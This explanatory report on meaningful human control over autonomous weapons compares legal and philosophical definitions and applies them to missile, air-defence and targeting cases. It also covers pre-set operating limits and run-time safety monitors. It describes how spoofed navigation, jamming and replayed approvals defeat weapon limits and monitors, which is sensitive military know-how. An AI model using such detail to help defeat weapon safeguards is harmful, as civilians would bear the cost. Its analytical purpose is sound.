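- **Information.** The operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing each object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
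- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The words "individual attacks" matter because the law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether it is lawful. One attack can include several shots at several objects, but Article 36 (2016) argued that this duty bars a machine from going from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Otherwise an armed force could describe a week of searching across a province as a single attack and judge it only once.

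The group tested its idea on weapons already in service. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses the SMArt 155, a German artillery shell whose sensors search a small area for objects such as armoured vehicles. The commander chooses the area shortly before firing but does not choose which object the shell hits. If the sensors detected only engine heat, a tractor or a school bus could match. The commander's control then depends on the size of the search area and the length of the search.

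By 2016 the group's list also required predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a chance to intervene in time if a weapon operates for a long period. The requirement for "adequate" information in the 2013 version had become one for "accurate" information, a change that matters when an enemy has falsified the data.

### Three fuller accounts

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that control has three essential components:

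1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained on it, so that control is effective.

Under these components, pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not count as meaningful human control. They do not require any one person to know everything. A pilot who bombs a building can rely on the staff who chose it, and each person is accountable for their own part.

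*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia of going outside, for example, may see a reason to go out and help a neighbour but be unable to act on it. The paper applies the theory to whole systems of people and machines, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

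Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They explain this in conditional terms. The system would detect children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and it would hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to do so. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

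"Tracing" requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

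Two consequences are surprising. First, nobody has to approve each attack shortly before it happens, provided that the system reliably follows the right reasons. Second, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which makes the attack the commander's own crime.

Amoroso and Tamburrini define meaningful human control by three roles that a person must fill every time the weapon is used. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person stops a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm. As an *accountability attractor*, the person meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a human being, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

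They also propose that, by default, a person should have to choose the target (level 1 or 2 on the five-level scale they adapted from Sharkey) unless states have jointly agreed an exception. Human supervision with a veto might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons that attack only objects. They reject attacks without further human involvement, unless the limits of time and space are so tight that each choice of target is still clearly a person's.

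### Judgement, control and involvement

Governments have mostly avoided the word "meaningful". Their alternatives sound similar but differ on whether anyone must be able to affect a weapon after launch.

| Wording | Source | Must anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Article 36 | Possibly, if the weapon operates for a long time |
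| Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | US directive | Not in general |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | CCW draft, December 2025 | It should be possible, or the weapon should disable itself |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | UK policy, 2022 | Not necessarily |
| Appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | NATO principles for AI, 2021 | Yes, if the system behaves in unintended ways |

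The United States defended its choice of words in a 2018 paper for the CCW expert group. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, for example by reflexively approving whatever strikes the weapon recommended. A commander can also exercise judgement without having later control, for example by thinking hard before launching a missile that nobody can recall. The CCW wording covers both judgement and control.

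The choice of wording would affect a weapon like the Harpy, one version of which can search for radars for up to nine hours. Under the US standard, senior officials could decide it is enough that a commander carefully chose the area and time of launch. British policy could allow the same, because it counts setting a system's operating parameters as a form of human involvement. Article 36's wording is harder to satisfy. If the Harpy found a radar in the eighth hour, beside a hospital that was not there at launch, nobody would have judged that attack in the circumstances at the time.

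The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 is more detailed than the national phrases. Under it, states "should" keep a human legal assessment within a responsible chain of command, limit the scale of the operation in advance, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the chair moved the phrase from among the existing duties under the law of war to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

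Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way of complying with existing law from people who see it as a new rule. On the second view, a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal. Türkiye rejected that reading of the group's final report. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

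Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts either "meaningful human control" or the CCW's phrase, but asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It also objects that the chair deleted a requirement for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects. A similar requirement was back by July, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). None of this wording is binding yet, because a review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

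### Four test cases

The accounts are easiest to compare by applying them to four cases. In the first, a fighter pilot identifies an enemy aircraft, locks a heat-seeking missile onto it and fires, and cannot call the missile back. In the second, the air-defence battery is in automatic mode with airliners nearby, and the crew can only switch it off. In the third, an operator approves 100 proposed targets an hour. In the fourth, a diligent operator spends several minutes on one target and reads everything on the screen, but an enemy has spoofed the data and the operator has no independent source to check it against. The verdicts below come from applying each account's wording to these cases.

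| Case | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled, in conditions the pilot understands | Controlled |
| Battery in automatic mode | Only if a whole raid counts as one attack | Controlled, if the crew knows enough about the airspace | Not controlled, if it cannot tell airliners from missiles | Not controlled |
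| 100 approvals an hour | Not controlled | Not controlled, unless others have checked the targets | Possibly controlled, by the commander | Not controlled |
| Spoofed data | Not controlled | Arguably controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Everyone accepts the heat-seeking missile because the pilot chose the target aircraft and knows how the weapon behaves. Horowitz and Scharre explicitly include weapons that nobody can recall among those that can be under meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini place missiles that lock onto a preselected target at their highest level of human control. Tracking also requires the pilot to know when the missile could follow the wrong engine. The seeker follows heat whether or not the source is hostile, so it may follow a friendly aircraft that crosses its path.

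Opinions differ more over the battery's automatic mode. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defensive weapons as controlled because people write the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the weapon on and can switch it off. But their second component requires people to have enough information to act lawfully, and a crew that leaves the battery on automatic without knowing the airliners' schedules lacks that information. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow supervision alone only for a weapon that defends against objects, and a battery that may hit an airliner fits that description poorly. The crew also cannot prevent the first shot, so it cannot act as a fail-safe for the first airliner.

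An operator asked to approve a hundred targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. If the software is wrong about one target in ten, the operator has to find ten errors an hour. Spending five minutes on each target would take more than eight people working without a break. The operator actively approves each target and could refuse, but has little information on which to base a refusal. Horowitz and Scharre would accept the arrangement only if other staff had already examined each target properly.

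On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the commander could control the strikes even though the operator does not. Suppose the commander knows the error rate, understands that the approvals catch few mistakes, and orders the pace anyway. The system then does what the commander wants, and its results trace back to someone who understands it. But if the commander believes that the operators catch the errors, while the operators believe that someone has already vetted the software, nobody meets the tracing condition.

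The diligent operator who receives spoofed data is the hardest case. Horowitz and Scharre judge whether operators are informed by what they know about the target, weapon and context, and by that standard this operator's decision is reasonable. Horowitz and Scharre's third component might still fail if nobody tested the weapon against spoofing. Tracking fails whatever the operator does, because the system would show the same picture whether the lorry carried rockets or refugees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give erroneous sensor data as an example of this failure.

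Their verdict is more convincing because it separates control from blame. The law of war judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so this operator has probably committed no crime. But an enemy who decides what appears on the screen has partly chosen the target. Counting the operator as in control would give the armed force no reason to look for a second source of information.

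### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

Critics have said from the start that "meaningful" could mean anything. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the term might become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appears to settle the problem. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were also leaving out what humans should control, so it was unclear whether they meant weapons, critical functions or individual attacks.

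Article 36 replied that it meant the word "meaningful" to open a negotiation. "Appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would leave open the same question of how much control is enough. The group preferred "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" ties the answer to each context. This reply is partly fair, and the law of war already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible". But armed forces have decades of practice, manuals and court judgments to help them apply those words, and they have little such guidance for "meaningful".

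Others have tried to supply a test. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, suggests assessing time, geography and discernment. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer if-then rules. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make tracking and tracing easier for designers to use, and starts by removing an ambiguity. These proposals cover what to examine, but the people applying them still have to decide how many minutes or square kilometres are too many.

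The four cases suggest that the vagueness is limited. Under every account, the pilot has meaningful control over the missile, and the person who presses a button when a light comes on does not. The accounts differ on automatic defences and false data, so a treaty's wording would have to settle those cases. Some diplomats may prefer to leave them open, since governments that disagree about automatic defences can all sign a text that calls for meaningful control.

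### Does it demand too much of existing weapons?

Even weapons that nobody wants to ban would not meet the strictest definitions, so those definitions do little to identify what is new about autonomy. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that since the catapult, people have fired at places they could not fully see, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling.

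This objection defeats the 2014 wording, but it has less force against Article 36's call for adequate or accurate information. It also assumes that current practice is acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre derived their components from weapons in use, so those weapons naturally meet them. In a related statement, their think tank, CNAS (2015), said it was describing how people control weapons today, without judging whether states should adopt the concept.

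Existing weapons have caused this kind of problem. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which nobody controls once they are in the ground. Horowitz and Scharre cite the 2003 Patriot shootings as a real example of an "accountability gap", in which a machine's error leaves no person responsible, even though they count supervised air defences as controlled.

Armed forces sometimes reach the same conclusion. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search for vehicles by itself within an area its user had marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could guide onto a chosen target with a laser. The missile was legal and worked as designed, but its users wanted more control in places where civilians lived.

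### The moral crumple zone

A requirement for human control can also harm the person who is supposed to exercise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

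One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators reasonably took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. The operator with 100 targets an hour is in a similar position, because when a strike kills the wrong family, the records will show who pressed "approve" but may not include the decision to allow 36 seconds per target.

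Amoroso and Tamburrini's term "accountability attractor" sounds like a description of a crumple zone. They would answer that a person must fill all three roles at once. Someone who cannot act as a fail-safe lacks meaningful control, so their presence does not satisfy the rule. Tracing offers similar protection because it can lead past the operator to a commander, designer or tester. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who may be incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, an officer who sets an impossible pace is responsible for the later errors.

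The replies work in theory, but an inquiry may not follow them. Operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system lets them do their job, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make such checks possible. But a junior operator in wartime may have no practical way to refuse a badly designed console, so a rule on human control should also hold someone senior responsible for the pace of work, the quality of the display and the number of staff.

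Military cases do not always fit Elish's pattern. The US Navy disciplined nobody over the Vincennes, and the British inquiry into the lost Tornado looked well beyond the Patriot's crew. In war, the greater danger may be that responsibility spreads so widely that no one answers for the deaths. The remedy for both dangers is to record before an operation who is responsible for what, and whether each person has the time and information to meet that responsibility.

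### The argument from human dignity

Apart from concerns about mistakes and responsibility, some people argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes no mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people owe each other some recognition as persons even in war, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that recognition. When a machine selects a target, no one has decided that this particular person should die. The Holy See has also told the UN that leaving such decisions to machines is wrong in principle.

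Susanne Burri, another philosopher, replies that a machine cannot be disrespectful, any more than a lion hunting its prey can. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this plays down the moral weight of taking or sparing a life, and reduces the decision to checking that the target is legitimate. A stronger criticism of Sparrow's argument is that soldiers in ordinary war rarely give their enemies the recognition he describes. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away knows nothing about the soldiers in it. And if a machine killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, its opponents would have to explain why human intention was worth the additional civilian deaths.

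The argument is therefore a weak basis for rejecting every autonomous weapon, and it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles. It has more force against a weapon that searches for people by their shape or heat, because the machine then reduces a person to a pattern. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. In its August paper, it proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not pose a serious risk of unlawful attack on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

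## Limits set before launch and enforced during the mission

Before launch, an armed force can forbid a drone to attack people. It can also restrict what types of object the drone may attack, where and for how long it may search, and how many targets it may hit. These limits matter most when nobody can communicate with the drone during its mission. People disagree about whether setting them counts as controlling the weapon.

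### Can people control a weapon in advance?

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He considers the usual talk of people in, on or out of the loop misleading because it covers only the last moments of a strike, and a loop that includes planning always has a person in it. He wants the Pentagon to specify what a commander must do before activating such a weapon, and to accept those steps as sufficient human judgement.

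Under his proposal, trained and certified staff would plan each mission, and a commander with explicit authority would approve it. A division might have to approve weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could approve less controversial ones. The plan would set flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. If something went wrong, the unit would have to report and investigate it.

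Deveraux points to weapons that already worked this way. The CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one. Its designers built it to ignore surface ships, but nobody chose the particular submarine or the moment of attack.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the decisions people make from the design stage onwards are important but cannot replace control at the point of use. Someone who plans an attack relies on assumptions, for example that enemy soldiers are using a certain house. If the soldiers leave, the house may no longer be a lawful target, and the weapon may be unable to detect the change.

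The disagreement is about how well a commander can foresee the situation at the moment of attack. This is easier in deep water, where few things other than a submarine sound like one, than in a town, where a street can fill with people in minutes. Boulanin and colleagues accept that users can sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching a target profile will be a lawful target, as with a weapon that attacks only warships or incoming missiles. Deveraux expects the first autonomous weapons to stay well away from civilians. Both sides might therefore agree about many missions at sea or in a desert.

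A rough calculation shows why the size and length of a mission matter so much. Suppose that objects the weapon could mistake for a target enter each square kilometre at a steady rate:

expected wrong objects = rate × area × time

If one such object enters each square kilometre every 50 hours, a weapon that searches four square kilometres for 15 minutes has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting a wrong object. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours would meet 18 on average. The rate is invented and real traffic is not steady, but a commander could make a sound judgement in advance about the short mission and could hardly do so for the long one.

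The Pentagon similarly decided against fielding the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon that hunted for vehicles, despite testing it successfully. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as saying that leaders considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

One of Deveraux's own examples shows how a plan can go out of date. He imagines loitering munitions that watch a road the enemy needs for supplies and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three lorries carrying refugees or food would also meet that condition. He acknowledges that strikes could happen without anyone knowing about them, so a plan could become unsound within hours without the commander finding out.

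The commander also needs good evidence of how the weapon behaves. Schraagen, who likewise places much of human control in the planning stage, repeats a warning that engineers can demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions. Planning gives people control only over situations that the planners foresaw and the testers reproduced. Operating limits are meant to keep the weapon within those situations.

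### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its operators

Boulanin and colleagues divide limits into three kinds, according to what people control.

*Limits on the weapon* cover its targets, where and how long it can operate, the effects of its warhead, and the conditions under which it must deactivate. They reduce uncertainty by restricting what the weapon can do.

*Limits on the environment* reduce uncertainty about what the weapon will encounter. An armed force can restrict the weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out with fences, warnings, or exclusion zones for ships and aircraft. These measures do not always work. Armies put fences and signs around minefields, but civilians kept stepping on mines.

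*Limits through human-machine interaction* require someone to watch the weapon and be able to intervene. Supervision does not make the situation more predictable, but it allows a person to respond to surprises. It also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

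people = vehicles + payloads + 1

Supervision needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (what the vehicle carries, such as a camera or a weapon), and one safety officer. One drone with one warhead needs three people, and 30 such drones need 61. An armed force that wants one operator to run 30 drones gives up most of this supervision, and should set tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to compensate.

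The same reasoning applies if an enemy may jam the radio link, because supervision could be lost during an attack. At a 2019 workshop in Stockholm, Boulanin and colleagues explored such trade-offs using fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of limits suited every mission, but most missions needed all three kinds. They thought weapons that attack people would probably always need some human supervision or direct control, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

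### How each limit works and how it fails

Target lists define which profiles a weapon may attack, and no-strike lists mark places it must avoid. A narrow profile reduces mistakes, but an enemy who knows that a drone attacks only tracked vehicles can protect a radar by mounting it on an ordinary lorry. No-strike lists usually consist of map coordinates, so an error in the drone's estimate of its own position shifts every protected area by the same amount. If the estimate is wrong by 400 metres, a protected circle with a radius of 300 metres around a hospital no longer covers the hospital.

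**Area limits** fail in the same way, so planners need to leave a margin around the edge, and longer missions need a wider one. If a spoofer shifts the drone's apparent position by half a metre a second, as in the early stage of the yacht experiment, the error reaches 450 metres after 15 minutes and 900 metres after 30. A margin of 500 metres is enough for the shorter mission but not the longer one.

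**Time limits** need a trustworthy clock. Many machines take the time from satellite navigation, so someone who fakes the signal could turn the clock back and prolong the mission. An internal timer that counts the seconds since launch avoids this problem. Even a cheap quartz timer with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than 0.04 seconds in half an hour.

**Caps on engagements** are simple for a munition that can explode only once, but harder for a group. If ten drones share a cap of three strikes and lose contact with one another, each may still have a count of zero when it finds a target, so all ten may attack. Arming only three of them before launch is safer. A cap also limits the number of mistakes but does not prevent the first one.

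Under **approval that expires**, the weapon may attack only while it has a recent approval, and it must stop if no renewal arrives before that approval runs out. An enemy could record a renewal message and send it again later, so each message needs a signature and a number that the weapon accepts only once. Operators may also renew from habit, without checking whether anything has changed.

**Abort commands** work only if the operator has a link to the weapon and enough time to use it. A drone that dives from 600 metres away at 60 metres a second hits its target in ten seconds. If the video takes one second to reach the operator and the abort command takes another to reach the drone, the operator has at most eight seconds to notice a school bus and send the command. According to Boulanin and colleagues, delays between a decision and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes.

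**Self-deactivation** means that a weapon disarms, lands, returns or destroys itself when it reaches a limit or loses contact. Deveraux reads US policy as requiring a weapon to return to base or self-destruct if it cannot finish within its limits and cannot get new instructions. The directive itself requires the weapon to stop or seek further input, which leaves designers more choice. Any of these actions can fail. A self-destruct charge may not detonate, leaving a live warhead on the ground, and a drone with false position data may land in enemy territory, as Iran claims an American drone did in 2011.

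### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can thoroughly check a short program of fixed rules, but they cannot test every response of a complex controller, especially one that has learned its behaviour from data, so testing alone cannot show that it will always stay within its limits. In run-time assurance, the complex controller runs the mission while a simpler monitor checks each command and overrides any that would break a limit.

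In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) designed such a monitor for small satellites that inspect another satellite. At each step, the main controller calculates a command for how hard to fire the thrusters. If the command satisfies every limit, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor calculates the closest command that does.

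The monitor has to act early, because a craft that has already reached a limit may be moving too fast to stop. It therefore tracks a safety margin, h, which is positive while the craft is safe, and requires that

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α(h) is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. In a simplified case, h is the distance to the edge of a forbidden zone and α(h) is 0.01 × h. With 100 metres left, the craft may approach the edge at up to one metre a second. With ten metres left, the limit is ten centimetres a second, and at the edge the craft may not move any closer.

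Dunlap and colleagues assumed a 12-kilogram craft with weak thrusters, and treated it and its target as spheres with a five-metre radius, so the two collide when their centres are ten metres apart. The craft must be able to brake in time, stay under a speed cap that falls as it gets closer, and avoid a collision for 500 seconds if its thrusters fail. This table applies their values to a craft heading straight for its target. The last column ignores how orbital motion bends the path, though their monitor accounts for it.

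| Distance between centres | Fastest speed that allows braking in time | Speed cap | Fastest speed that is safe for 500 s without thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 8.7 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.98 m/s |
| 100 m | 3.7 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 40 m | 2.2 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 20 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

At 40 metres, a craft with working thrusters could brake from more than two metres a second. To allow for thruster failure, its approach speed should be limited to six centimetres a second, about 36 times lower.

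Dunlap and colleagues then ran many simulations with several inspectors around one target. They found cases in which the craft could not be kept safe when each had its own monitor, but none when a single monitor controlled the whole group. However, a single monitor needs reliable links to every craft, so it is a poor choice where those links may fail.

They also gave each craft a fuel budget, but kept it separate from the monitor's other limits because a monitor that forbids further use of the thrusters to save fuel cannot also use them to prevent a collision. Other limits can conflict too. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) applies the technique to the direction a craft points, and explains that satisfying several safety limits at once, at all times, is difficult. For craft that inspect space stations, *Architecting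 Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (2026) proposes a hierarchy of fallbacks for when something fails or the craft does not move as its software predicted.

Even a monitor with flawless code will fail if its measurements are wrong. In April 2005 NASA launched DART, a spacecraft meant to approach the satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It hit the satellite instead. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that one of DART's GPS receivers gave a speed that was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, and the navigation software could not correct for it. DART then missed an imaginary sphere in space by less than two metres. Passing through that sphere would have switched on an accurate distance sensor.

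DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of collision, the data showed DART 130 metres from the satellite and moving away at 0.3 metres a second, when it was actually approaching at 1.5 metres a second. Staff on the ground had noticed navigation errors and high fuel use, but could do nothing because DART had no means of receiving commands. Its designers considered the lack of a command link consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

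A monitor like Dunlap and colleagues' would have failed on the same data, because the safety margin would have appeared to be growing. It needs its own distance sensor to be useful in such a case. A monitor on a weapon can check whether a drone is within its permitted area and time limit, but no simple measurement shows whether a vehicle is a lawful target.

### Two sets of operating limits

This table gives illustrative limits for a loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars in open country and for a satellite that inspects a dead satellite in low orbit.

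| Limit | Loitering munition | Inspection satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A listed type of radar on a tracked vehicle, matched by both radio receiver and camera | One dead satellite, listed by catalogue number |
| Area | The inner 2 × 2 km of a 3 × 3 km area that planners have checked | Within 1,000 m of the target, but never closer than 40 m |
| Speed | No special limit | 5 cm/s from 60 m inwards |
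| Time | 15 minutes in the area, on an internal timer | One approach and five minutes of photographs |
| Number | One strike | Three approaches, with a quarter of the fuel kept for escapes |
| Approval | Lapses after five minutes unless an operator renews it | Needed at the 60 m hold point for each approach |
| If contact fails | Searches until the approval lapses, then flies to an empty area and destroys itself | Breaks off the approach and retreats to 100 m |

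The munition's limits depend on each other. In the 15 minutes it is allowed in the area, the slow spoofing described above would produce a position error of 450 metres, which is within the 500-metre margin. A larger error could still take it outside the area, so it should also compare its camera view with a map. The place where it destroys itself needs the same margin, because it would arrive there with the same position error.

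After losing contact, the munition can attack for at most five more minutes. Deveraux would probably allow the full 15, since he sees jammed areas as one of the main reasons for having such weapons. Planners cannot simply copy either limit from one place to another, because the rate of wrong objects varies. At the earlier rate of 0.02 an hour in each square kilometre, the difference between the limits is small, with about 0.007 wrong objects expected in five minutes and 0.02 in 15. Near a town where the rate was a hundred times higher, the expected numbers would be 0.7 and two, so even five minutes would be too long.

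The satellite's final approach has to fit into an eight-minute contact with the ground. Moving from 60 metres to 40 at five centimetres a second takes 400 seconds, which leaves controllers 80 seconds to look at the data and give permission. The satellite then takes its photographs and withdraws without further instructions. It turns back if it loses the signal during the approach, but not when the contact ends as expected, which happens on every orbit.

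### Why stopping is safe for one system and dangerous for another

If the munition gives up its search over empty fields, its owner loses a drone and a chance to hit a radar. If the satellite shut down when it lost contact, it would keep moving. From 40 metres away, at five centimetres a second on a straight path, it would collide in about ten minutes, and the next contact might not come for 88 minutes. The 500 seconds of safe drifting that Dunlap and colleagues require would run out long before anyone could help.

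The satellite therefore has to use its thrusters to reach a safe position. A good place to wait is 100 metres behind the target on the same orbit, where it can stay almost still relative to the target without using its thrusters. If it stops directly above or below the target, the difference between their orbits will soon carry it away.

Stopping the machine is safe only if its inaction causes no harm, and that can change during a mission. A munition can safely break off its search, but if it turns away in the last second of a dive, it may hit a nearby house. Designers have to decide at what point in the dive it should stop obeying an abort command, or whether it should explode in the air instead. For the air-defence battery, stopping is dangerous while missiles are approaching.

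### Strict control by default

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule is that a person must choose every target, so the loitering munition could not search by itself unless states had jointly agreed an exception. One exception they suggest would let a machine select a target again at the scene if planners had already chosen it and a person confirmed beforehand that nothing had changed. The same arrangement might be acceptable against crewed targets on the high seas or in a desert, where no civilians are present. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would count against an exception, because it makes a weapon less predictable. They would accept missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves, since a person has in effect chosen those tanks. Four square kilometres of countryside would probably be too large to qualify.

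A strict default has the advantage of covering weapons nobody has thought of yet. The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or attack people, and restrict the others. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, a new kind of weapon would start under full human control, and a government that wanted looser control would have to persuade the other governments.

Deveraux prefers the opposite default, forbidding certain actions and leaving commanders to judge everything else in context. He concedes that allowing attacks only on easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, would answer the most pressing international concerns, but argues that it would make the weapons less useful. He also warns that letting only the most senior officials approve their use would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units could rarely use.

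Limits can also help an enemy. A mobile radar may escape during the wait for approval. An enemy who knows the munition's limits can jam its link until the approval lapses, switch the radar off for 15 minutes, or park it next to a hospital.

The objection about speed is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where Amoroso and Tamburrini are willing to accept supervision with a veto. It is weaker for a search that staff have planned for hours. Because an enemy could exploit known limits, governments have good reason to keep the exact numbers secret and vary them, but they could still publish the kinds of limit they use. An enemy that switches off a radar for 15 minutes to hide it also cannot use it to guide missiles during that time.

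Jamming is the hardest problem for a strict default. If a person must choose each radar, the munition is useless as soon as its link fails, and the link is often worst near radars deep in enemy territory. An armed force bound by this rule would need an agreed exception for such missions. Otherwise it would have to attack those radars with crewed aircraft, at greater risk to its pilots, or with missiles aimed at known positions.

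## National and international rules up to the end of 2026

In the United States, the Pentagon itself has most of the authority to enforce operating limits on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so it binds the department's own staff and commanders, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The law of war binds everyone who fights, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

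### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. Before the weapon enters service, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman.

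In the first round, the reviewers examine the design and plans. They must verify that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intends, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second round, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and have shown that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. They must also verify that a system exists to detect later changes in the weapon's surroundings, its use or the data it receives.

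The loitering munition in the earlier example, which searches for air-defence radars by itself, would need both approvals. It would need both again if the army wanted it to search for lorries, or changed its software beyond what the officials had approved.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously in any mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, and that strike only objects
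- operator-supervised weapons that strike only objects and defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against objects

Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of why each one is exempt. The air-defence battery would probably qualify for the exemption when it protects the airfield. It is less certain to qualify when it protects the town, because the exemption refers to "installations with personnel".

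Two sensible reasons for exempting defensive weapons are that armed forces have used them for decades and that a crew under missile attack needs them to work fast. But the exemption means that senior officials look least closely at the weapons whose crews have the least time to catch a mistake, such as the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

### Waivers and what Congress learns about them

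In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate human judgment still apply.

According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, the US secretary of defense is now legally required to notify the defence committees in Congress in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

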